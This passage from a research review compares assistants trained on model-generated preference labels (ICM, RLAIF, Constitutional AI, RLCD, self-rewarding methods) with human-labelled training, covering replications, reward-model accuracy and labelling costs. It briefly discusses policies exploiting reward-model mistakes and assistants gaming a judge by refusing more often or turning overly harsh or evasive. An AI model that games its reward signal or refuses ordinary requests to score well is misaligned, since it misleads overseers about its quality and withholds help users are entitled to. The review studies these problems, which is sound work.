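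Removing the space slightly improved the untrained model's accuracy and improved the accuracy of prompts with random labels somewhat more. The published starting scores were therefore probably too low, which makes ICM's improvement look larger than it was. ICM's scores may have been too low for the same reason, so comparisons between ICM and the simple methods are only approximate.

The flaw also weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments against contamination, the possibility that Llama had already seen the benchmarks and their answers in pre-training. They point out that the base models scored close to chance when simply asked, which would be surprising if the models had memorized the answers. But a bad prompt can also produce low scores. Their other argument, that they had rewritten GSM8K and TruthfulQA as true-or-false tasks unlike the originals, still holds. Neither argument rules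 out contamination, and they acknowledge that they can't check Llama's training data.

### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to correct the prompts and run ICM again, but could not get the published code to work reliably. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it peaked at about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%, which was lower than the base model's accuracy when they prompted it directly.

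ICM's developers confirmed that the published results used these settings, and other researchers told the team about similar problems. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be fair, because finding the peak requires correct labels. One could instead use ICM's score to decide when to stop, but this would work only if the score fell along with the accuracy.

None of the ICM authors replied in the discussion under the post, but their paper describes an earlier replication in which one of them independently obtained the main findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using different code. The failure might therefore come from a problem specific to the public code, or from a search that works only in some settings. Either way, it casts more doubt on ICM as a practical algorithm than on the idea that a base model can label these datasets well, because the simple methods reached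 similar accuracy without ICM.

In another replication, *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, GitHub user mychiffonn got between 56% and 60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples in four runs. This version used different models and left out the consistency repairs, so it doesn't test the published result directly.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, shares no authors with the ICM paper and provides a stronger and more favourable test. The team applied ICM to 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", using four open base models. ICM's labels agreed with the crowdsourced ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels then did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. The comparison is not entirely equal, though, because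 the paper describes the human-label runs as starting from chat models and the ICM runs as starting from base models.

On a second benchmark, which covers several moral theories, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements. On utilitarian questions, which ask whether one situation is more pleasant than another, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels on most but not all of these tasks. As with Alpaca, people's judgements defined the right answers.

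Mahbub and colleagues also got ICM to work with the published settings, although each search took four to six hours. One of their tasks resembles ordinary preference labelling. The model predicts which of two responses a certain kind of user would prefer, for example someone who wants short, factual answers. With examples labelled by ICM, Llama 3.1 70B was right 78.7% of the time, against 79.2% with correctly labelled examples. They used the chat version of Llama for these predictions, which had learned from human feedback, so only the examples were free of human labels.

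This team repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score, which may have protected them from the kind of collapse Shrivastava and colleagues saw. But with the smallest model they tested, OLMo 3 7B, ICM's examples still made the results worse than no examples on three of the four datasets. They also warn that new kinds of data may require different settings. Choosing those settings would normally require correct labels, which an unsupervised method is meant to do without.

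ICM also did badly for some countries in the international survey, but a few human labels helped a lot. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues divided the data into parts, gave the correct answer to the question on which ICM was least certain in each, and ran the search again. With these four answers, accuracy rose by 33 points to 70%. With answers to four randomly chosen questions, it was only 42%. This shows how useful well-chosen human labels can be, but it also suggests that a handful of examples can greatly change the answers the search settles on.

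## How do assistants trained without human labels compare with human-supervised ones?

On small public datasets, a base model's own labels were about as useful as 2,000 human ones, but those tests produced classifiers, not assistants that answer requests. To compare assistants, Wen and colleagues ran two experiments. In each, they trained two assistants from the same Claude base model, one using a reward model built on ICM's labels and the other using one built on human labels. In the first version of their paper, the unsupervised assistant won 60% of comparisons. In the revision, which used a stronger model and much longer training, the two assistants scored the same on average, but the unsupervised one was worse at maths and code.

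### The Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant

In the first experiment, published in June 2025, Wen and colleagues sampled nearly 400,000 pairs of responses from the preference data Anthropic used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without using the human labels, they labelled 6,000 of the pairs with ICM, in which the Claude 3 Haiku base model judged which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a first reward model on those 6,000 labels, used it to label the other pairs, and trained the final reward model on the full set.

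ICM itself produced only about 1.5% of the 400,000 labels. The first reward model was trained on those 6,000 pairs and labelled the other 394,000. If it had learned a bias from its training pairs, such as favouring long answers, the labels it produced would have had the same bias, and the final reward model would have learned it too.

The final reward model nevertheless picked the better answer on 75.0% of RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels. The human labels were good, since a reward model trained on them did much better than one trained on Alpaca. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the labels and the complexity of the examples. The 2.8-point lead is probably not due to chance in which pairs the test includes. If exactly one of the two reward models is right on 30% of the roughly 3,000 pairs, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.8 to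 4.8 points. A second training run might still have given a different lead.

The researchers then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one against each reward model, for 20,000 episodes. In each episode, the assistant answered a prompt and the reward model scored the answer. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded both assistants' answers, and the unsupervised assistant won 60% of the comparisons.

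Wen and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they made. A win rate of 60% rules out a tie, at the usual 95% confidence level, only if it comes from at least 93 comparisons. They probably made more than that, since a reward model can easily grade thousands of answers. Variation between training runs is a bigger uncertainty, because the result comes from a single pair of trained assistants.

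### Why the released Haiku was so much better

The same judge also compared the human-supervised baseline with Anthropic's publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to estimate the size of this gap. The unsupervised assistant's 60% win rate against the baseline corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, about a sixth of the 2.44-point lead that corresponds to the released model's 92% win rate. The researchers report no direct match between the two, but the formula predicts that the released model would win about 88% of the time.

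Wen and colleagues consider this unsurprising. Anthropic had trained the released model for much longer and on a much larger dataset, with a reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the older Claude 3 Haiku. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most. None of them is about who labelled the data, so the 92% is not evidence that human labels are better than ICM's. The judge may also have raised the figure, because Anthropic built it for its own commercial training and it may score responses similarly to the reward model used to train the released Haiku.

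The 60% win rate is limited evidence because both experimental assistants fell far short of what Anthropic had already made from the same base model, and the source of the labels could matter more in longer training. The longer a policy trains, the more of its reward model's mistakes it exploits, so two reward models that seem equally good after 20,000 episodes may not seem so after 200,000. In the paper's introduction, Wen and colleagues conclude that the method is "practically useful for post-training frontier models into general assistants", but a win over a lightly trained baseline can't establish that. They are more careful in one sentence of their blog post, where they write that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model prefers the unsupervised assistant.

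The experiment may also have relied indirectly on human feedback. The paper doesn't identify who or what wrote the answers in the 400,000 pairs. If earlier Claude assistants wrote them, human preferences influenced the answers, although not the choice between the two in each pair.

### The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant

For the revision, Wen and colleagues ran a new experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 preference pairs using the scalable variant of ICM. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels for the same pairs, which are of the quality Anthropic uses for its commercial models. This design is cleaner than that of the first experiment, where an intermediate reward model produced most of the labels. The researchers also note that Claude 4 Sonnet's pre-training text did not include the production data, so the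 base model could not have memorized the human labels.

Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes, 12.5 times as many as in the first experiment. Both then answered the RewardBench prompts, and a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the answers. Their average scores were about the same, but the unsupervised assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. It also learned up to 2.5 times faster, measured by the number of episodes needed to reach a given score.

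Whether two assistants "match on average" can depend on the averaging method. RewardBench has 1,431 reasoning prompts, which cover maths and code, and 1,554 prompts across chat, hard chat and safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that the unsupervised assistant were 0.2 points ahead in each of those three categories and 0.2 points behind on reasoning. It would lead by less than 0.01 points in an average over all prompts, which is effectively a tie, but by 0.1 points in an average that weighted the four categories equally. The scores in each category are therefore more informative than the overall tie.

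A developer might not mind ICM's weakness in maths and code, because programs can check many answers in those fields, as they do in the training of Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1. Labels matter more in chat and safety, which have no such check and where ICM did better. A developer could therefore use ICM for open-ended requests and automatic checks for maths and code. Wen and colleagues didn't train an assistant this way, and ICM's weakness would still matter for maths and code requests that no program can check.

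### How good were the reward models?

An appendix to the revision compares reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet, each trained on 512 or 5,000 pairs. The table gives their average RewardBench accuracy. Wen and colleagues report the ICM averages directly but describe most of the human-label results only by comparison. For example, they write that 5,000 ICM labels beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. Those percentages could be percentage points or relative differences, so the table gives a range covering both.

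| Reward model's base | 512 ICM labels | 512 human labels | 5,000 ICM labels | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 54–60% (calculated) | 69% | Slightly below 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 73–75% (calculated) | 79% | Above 79% |

Wen and colleagues emphasize that ICM does much better than human supervision when human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers, based on a comparison of 5,000 model-made labels with 512 human ones. When both Sonnet reward models learned from 512 examples, they were about equally accurate, so ICM's advantage on Sonnet came from having about ten times as many examples, not from better labels. That advantage is still practical, because unlabelled pairs are cheap. On Haiku, ICM was ahead even with equal numbers of labels.

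The researchers add that ICM's lead over training on a few hundred human labels would probably grow, because ICM could use far more than 5,000 unlabelled pairs. The evidence for this is mixed. ICM's accuracy rose by five or six points when it used 5,000 pairs instead of 512, but most of the simpler unsupervised methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested stopped improving beyond about 2,000 examples.

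With 5,000 labels of each kind, the human-supervised Sonnet reward model did better than the one trained without human labels. Much of its lead came from two difficult test sets, Chat Hard and a set of maths problems called "Math-debiased". Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but the human-supervised Sonnet model got 66% right.

On Chat Hard, the reward model trained on human labels was better at rejecting wrong answers that looked good. This fits poorly with the main argument against human labels, which is that people reward answers for looking good. One explanation is that careful labellers can spot such errors in ordinary requests, where they have enough time and knowledge. They may not be able to on harder questions, and RewardBench can't test that well because people had to verify which of its answers were better.

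### Why the conclusion changed

The abstract of the first version states that the unsupervised assistant outperforms its human-supervised counterpart, but the revised abstract states only that it matches its counterpart on average. The blog post describes only the Haiku experiment, so someone who reads just the post gets the stronger claim. The table shows how the two experiments differ.

| | First version (June 2025) | Revision |
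|---|---|---|
| Base model of the assistants | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Base model of the reward models | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference pairs | Nearly 400,000: 6,000 labelled by ICM, the rest by a reward model | 5,000, all labelled by ICM's scalable variant |
| RewardBench accuracy: ICM labels, human labels | 75.0%, 72.2% | 79%, above 79% |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
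| Judge | Reward model of the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model based on Claude 4 Opus |
| Measure | Win rate | Average score on RewardBench prompts |
| Result for the unsupervised assistant | Won 60% | Equal on average, better on chat and safety, worse on maths and code |

Too many things changed at once to attribute the new conclusion to any one of them. Part of the change might not be real, since an assistant can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score.

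The strength of the base model is a likely cause, because the reward models show the same pattern. ICM's labels produced better reward models than human labels did on Claude 3 Haiku, slightly better ones on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and worse ones on Claude 4 Sonnet. A weak model may be unable to learn from the extra quality of careful human labels. This would also explain why the human-supervised reward model lost in the first experiment, even though it was trained on far more human labels than the human-supervised one that won in the revision.

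If this is right, the trend is unwelcome for a method meant for very capable models. With 5,000 pairs, moving from Haiku to Sonnet raised accuracy by ten points for ICM and by more for training on human labels. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are far better than people at the tasks. They reason that a model's own labels are limited by what it already knows, which is a disadvantage while people know more and an advantage once the model knows more. The results don't contradict this, since people could judge most RewardBench tasks well. But they do show that using a stronger model isn't enough unless it is also better at the task than the people labeling it.

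The length of training may also have mattered. In the revision, the unsupervised assistant learned faster, but the human-supervised one had caught up by the end. If the two Haiku assistants followed the same pattern, a comparison after 20,000 episodes, 8% of the revision's training length, would have come before the human-supervised assistant caught up. The first version gives results only for the end of training, so readers can't check this.

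### How a weaker reward model can train an equal assistant

The human-supervised Sonnet reward model was more accurate, but it didn't produce a better assistant overall. Malik and colleagues had already found that above a certain level, extra accuracy in a reward model makes little difference to the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this that could also explain the faster learning.

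Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the answers a policy is likely to write receive nearly the same score, the policy gets little indication of which way to change. The researchers, all at Princeton, measure this separation by the reward variance, which for a given prompt is

average of (score of an answer − average score of the policy's answers)²

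They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The constant depends on the policy and the training settings but not on the reward model.

Suppose a policy is likely to give one of four equally probable answers to a prompt. Reward model A scores them, from worst to best, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125, because it uses the rest of its scale for answers this policy hardly ever writes. Reward model B scores the same answers, in the same order, −0.6, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.8. It ranks one of the six pairs incorrectly, but its variance is 0.25, 2,000 times as high. Although A is more accurate, the minimum training time is therefore about 12.6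 times as long with A as with B.

Razin and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. They prove this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, assuming exact calculations where real training uses samples. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some experiments, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model's scores for the answers were further apart.

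The paper also shows that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. This is another reason for caution about the Haiku experiment, in which the reward models and the assistants came from different base models. The researchers also warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the policy's answers differ a lot from those in the benchmark. RewardBench accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of how well either reward model ranked the Sonnet assistants' answers.

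Razin and colleagues do not discuss ICM, so applying their theory to it is speculative, though plausible. ICM chooses labels that are easy to predict from one another, whereas human labels include disagreements. If labellers choose the better of two answers 75% of the time, a well-fitted reward model scores those answers 1.1 points apart. If the labels follow one standard 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9 points and the variance is about seven times as high. Based on the formula for minimum time alone, a 2.5-fold difference in speed would correspond to a 16-fold difference in variance. However, developers often rescale rewards before training, which would cancel any difference that was the same for every prompt. Comparing how widely each reward model's scores vary across the starting policy's answers would test the idea directly.

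An overconfident reward model, which exaggerates the gaps between answers' scores, could help an assistant learn quickly but also bring it sooner to the point where its answers start to get worse. In the discussion under Wen and colleagues' forum post, one commenter worried that overconfident scores would make an assistant more likely to exploit its reward model's mistakes. Another replied that the real danger is a reward model that ranks bad answers above good ones, and that multiplying every score by a constant changes no ranking. The second commenter is right about the rankings, but training also includes a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the assistant can drift further. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a weaker penalty worked like longer training, which raises true quality at first and can lower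 it later.

The equal averages may also have a simpler cause. The ICM reward model was weaker on the difficult maths set, and the assistant trained with it was worse at maths and code but better at chat and safety. The reward model's weakness may therefore have carried over to the assistant, and the gains in chat and safety happened to offset it in the average.

### No person compared the assistants

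In both experiments, the only ratings of the assistants came from an Anthropic reward model, whose biases could have favoured either assistant. Neither comparison includes error bars for the assistants.

The results by category strengthen this concern. The unsupervised assistant did worse on maths, where answers are right or wrong and a competent judge's taste matters relatively little, and better on chat, where taste matters far more. The published scores could mean that ICM's labels are better where human labels are inconsistent, or equally that the Opus reward model favours the same kind of chat answer as the Sonnet base model.

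The safety result is similarly ambiguous. An assistant can raise its average score by getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound alarming or, if the judge gives refusals high scores, by refusing more often. Scoring the two kinds of request separately would show which had happened.

Human raters could have checked the chat result. Running the assistants' code and checking their final maths answers would show whether the unsupervised assistant makes more mistakes or only writes in a style that the judge scores lower.

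### Later comparisons

Anthropic has since retired the released versions of all three models that the two experiments started from. Its *Model deprecations* page dates the retirements to 19 February 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 20 April for Claude 3 Haiku and 15 June for Claude Sonnet 4. Even before then, outside researchers could not have repeated the experiments, because they would have needed the base models and Anthropic's preference data. No other laboratory appears to have published a similar comparison, in which researchers train two general assistants from the same base model, one with ICM's labels and the other with human labels.

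Some later work compares parts of the process. *Instructions are all you need (2025)* describes reinforcement learning for instructions with several constraints. The method generates preference pseudo-labels from how constraints accumulate across versions of an instruction. The researchers also labelled the data by hand and retrained the reward model. With about 14,000 examples, a tenth of them kept for testing, the model trained on hand labels was not significantly more accurate than the one trained on pseudo-labels. This supports the idea that a reward model does not need human labels if the task determines which answer is better. However, meeting a stated constraint is a narrower goal than being helpful, and some of the policies were already assistants, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy (2026)* uses no preference labels at all and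 calculates the reward from token probabilities.

Alizadeh and colleagues, who applied ICM to moral judgements, also compared it with chat models that had gone through ordinary commercial training. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 claims, such as that women have the right to equal pay. A model failed when it did not affirm the right. Base models failed on 12.0% of the claims on average, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for claims about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

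ICM has a built-in advantage on this test. It labels each claim in light of its labels for the others, so once it has affirmed a right for many groups, it will tend to affirm it for the next. The chat models judged each claim separately. The expected answer is also always that the person has the right, so ICM's known failure of giving every example the same label would produce a perfect score if that label were True. Adding false claims about the same groups would show whether ICM can distinguish true claims from false ones or is only repeating the same label.

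## What happens when an AI judge supplies the preferences?

ICM needs a long search because a base model often labels answers badly when asked directly which is better. A more common way to avoid human labels is to ask a better-prepared model, usually one with some training to follow instructions, and train on its choices. Reinforcement learning from this AI feedback is called RLAIF. In tests with human raters, it has matched training on human labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, and done better on harmlessness.

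### How a judge's choices become training data

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure using Google's PaLM 2 models. The judge receives instructions, a user's request and two answers numbered 1 and 2, followed by the words "Preferred Response=". The researchers read off the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1. The result, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is a soft label, which records both the judge's preference and its confidence.

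The order of the answers can affect the judge's choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model still picked the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest 56%. So they asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70%.

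A reward model then learns from this label by minimizing

−(0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p))

where p is the probability that its own scores give to the same answer under the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest when p is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores. With a plain label of 1 and 0, the loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart, so the reward model could become more confident than the judge was.

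Small changes to the judge's prompt affect its labels. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before choosing raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding worked examples didn't help on this task, and adding eight to a prompt with detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is its average rating, weighted by probability:

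sum over i from 1 to 10 of i × P(rating i)

The researchers then rescale this score to run from −1 to 1. This version has to run the judge throughout training, but it avoids a weakness of ordinary reward models, which are trained on the starting policy's answers and become outdated as the policy changes.

### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began at Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to make an assistant less harmful. Their "constitution" was a set of 16 short principles that the researchers wrote themselves. It covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, they kept using human preference labels, and their starting point was an assistant that had already gone through RLHF on those labels. The training then had six steps:

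1. The helpful assistant answers prompts that are meant to provoke harmful behaviour. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask the assistant to criticize its answer in light of a principle and then to rewrite it. They repeat this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The rewritten answer to the wifi request advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy.
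3. They fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers from the original assistant.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate judge picks the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle.
5. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
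6. They train the model from step 3 against that reward model by reinforcement learning.

People therefore supplied about 43% of the comparisons in step 5, including all those about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that a base model and extensive prompting could replace those labels too, but left this for future work.

Crowdworkers then talked with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They found the new assistants less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. The new assistants also almost never dodged a sensitive question with a stock phrase such as "I can't answer that".

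This comparison was unfair to the human labels. The workers who made them had picked the more harmless answer, which was often the evasive one. For the final test, Bai and colleagues asked workers to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objection over evasive ones. The human-supervised assistant was therefore tested on a different standard from the one it had learned, which the researchers think probably lowered its scores. The experiment is better evidence that AI labels are easy to revise. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive answers, it could rewrite a few principles, whereas fixing the human labels would have meant collecting new ones.

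Too much training on AI labels made the assistant overly harsh or led it to end its replies to most hostile prompts with lines like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the probabilities it gave were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

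### AI labels against human labels on the same answers

Lee and colleagues' main purpose was to compare AI and human labels on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Their tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. For each task, they took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had the largest PaLM 2 model label them again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a policy based on PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

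Three human raters ranked the summaries and helpful replies in each case. To measure harmlessness, raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them, because many pairs were equally safe. The starting model in the table is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Task and measure | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 59% |
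| Summaries: human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: human labels beat the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
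| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

AI and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpful replies, with no statistically significant difference between them. More than half of the gain on summaries came from writing longer ones, whether the policy had learned from AI or human labels.

The tie is somewhat surprising because reward models trained on human labels predicted other human preferences better on every task than those trained on AI labels, with 76.0% accuracy against 67.8% on helpful replies. This extra accuracy did not produce better policies, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a more accurate reward model often makes little difference to the result. Lee and colleagues add that the test favoured the reward models trained on human labels, because its answers came from the same kind of labeller.

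AI labels did clearly better than human labels at producing harmless replies. Changed instructions can't explain this result, because the raters weren't told to penalize evasion. But a policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so the result doesn't show which assistant people would rather use.

In these experiments the judge was much larger than the policy, so the policy might just have been copying a stronger model. Lee and colleagues checked this by using the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. In 68% of comparisons, raters still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's. For helpful replies, they had the starting model itself rate the answers, with no reward model. The trained policy beat the starting model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by using judgements it could already make, which is also the idea behind ICM.

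### Methods that start closer to the base model

All of Lee and colleagues' judges had already learned to follow instructions. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes Dromedary, an assistant built from Meta's base model LLaMA-65B without using an instruction-following model. Its training used fewer than 300 lines of human writing (195 prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples) and no preferences from people or an AI judge.

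The base model first generates new user requests from the 195 prompts. It then answers each one with the principles and examples in its context, noting beforehand which principles apply. In one example, a user asks who is president in 2025, and the model notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that it should say so. The researchers fine-tune the base model on the answers alone, without the principles or the notes. The fine-tuned model gave overly short answers and sometimes recited Wikipedia, so they prompted it to write at length and fine-tuned the base model again on those longer answers.

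Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary significantly surpassed Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on benchmark datasets. Dromedary was built from LLaMA-65B and Text-Davinci-003 from a different base model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what RLHF would have done for LLaMA-65B. Dromedary shows that a base model can produce its own training answers if people supply principles and a few examples. Askell and colleagues had earlier done something similar with 14 conversations.

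Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) gets preference pairs from a base model without asking it to judge anything. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) motivate the method by observing that two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a weak judge's choice between them is mostly noise. In one of their examples, both answers help a user smear someone, yet the judge gives one of them a 57.7% chance of being better.

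RLCD instead uses two versions of the prompt that differ by as little as one word, such as "harmless" and "harmful". The base model answers both, and RLCD automatically labels the answer to the first version as better. The prompts must be nearly identical because the reward model would otherwise learn any other difference between them. The rest of the method follows ordinary RLHF.

Yang and colleagues used base LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to generate the pairs, and trained the smaller model on them. Human raters gave the two answers in each comparison scores that add up to nine, so 4.5 each is a tie. The table shows the results on requests for advice or information.

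| Helpfulness: RLCD's score against the other model's | Pairs from the 7B model | Pairs from the 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained base model | 6.52, 2.48 | 6.42, 2.58 |
| AI feedback from the same model | 5.88, 3.12 | 4.51, 4.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the better answers only | 5.73, 3.27 | 5.72, 3.28 |

The advantage over AI feedback disappeared with the larger model, so contrasting prompts seem to help mainly when the judge is weak. They can also produce wrong labels. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the "better" answer isn't guaranteed to be better, since a model may misread the prompt or produce a poor answer by chance. It proposes having the model score the two answers as well.

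RLCD was clearly more helpful than the base model, using preference labels from the base model rather than from people or a model they had trained. None of the three main comparisons in Yang and colleagues' study is with a human-supervised model, so we can't tell from the study whether human labels would have done better.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples, then used it as both policy and judge. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs, trained the model on them with DPO, and repeated the cycle three times. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a scoring prompt for this method. Under that prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, added one at a time, with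 the first given if it is at all relevant and the second if it addresses a substantial part of the request.

Because the judge is the model being trained, its judgement can improve along with its answers, whereas an ordinary reward model stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues report that both improved, and that the final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. But those are other companies' products with different base models, and the benchmark's AI judge favours long answers. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. The Claude assistant trained on ICM's labels was also worse at maths than its human-supervised counterpart, which suggests that a model's own judgement is a weak guide in mathematics.

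### What the same money buys

The main attraction of AI labels is their price. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries costs about 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a person, but they compared equal numbers of human and AI labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal budgets instead.

The researchers estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 in labour alone. They based this on an earlier project in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 red-teaming conversations, where people try to provoke harmful answers. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote both sides of each conversation, playing a randomly chosen character as the user, and then wrote two versions of the last reply. Qwen-3-32B, an assistant from Alibaba, compared each pair 32 times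 in random order, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, nearly all of it for judging. AI labels have become much cheaper since 2023, when two judgements of a pair of summaries cost Lee and colleagues 6 cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 now buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

Banerjee and colleagues used these data to train the base models Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO on the pairs. A different AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the models' answers on 2,048 test prompts with reference answers that people had preferred.

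Training on synthetic data brought every model close to its best helpfulness result within a few hundred dollars. Training on HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, hardly improved on the untrained models at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, the price of 10,000 human-labelled pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

On summaries, training on human data never matched training on synthetic data. Llama won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data, and up to 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human-labelled pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. The researchers suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning damaged an ability the base model already had.

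Spending more on synthetic data did not improve the best results it could achieve, and sometimes made results worse. At the $1,000 level, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. One small model wrote every synthetic answer and one judge labelled them, so a stronger writer or judge might have raised the best results.

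Mixing the two sources did not help either. Human pairs cost about 130 times as much as synthetic ones, so even spending 99% of the budget on human data leaves enough for 1.3 synthetic pairs per human pair. The researchers tried spending 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data, but on average no mixture beat the better source alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from combining human and AI labels for summaries. Both teams simply pooled the data, though. Liu, Shi and Sun describe 2026 work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with mathematical guarantees about recovering human preferences.

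The human datasets also differed widely in quality. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, made all three models worse. Votes depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and Reddit comments don't read like an assistant's answers. HelpSteer3, which uses assistant answers judged by annotators following explicit guidelines, produced much better results.

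### How far to trust the budget comparison

To check gpt-oss-20b against human judgement, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 of its comparisons for each task. The agreement rates were:

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 80% | 60% |
| The first person with the judge | 72% | 78% |
| The second person with the judge | 76% | 66% |
| A second AI judge with the first | 84% | 66% |

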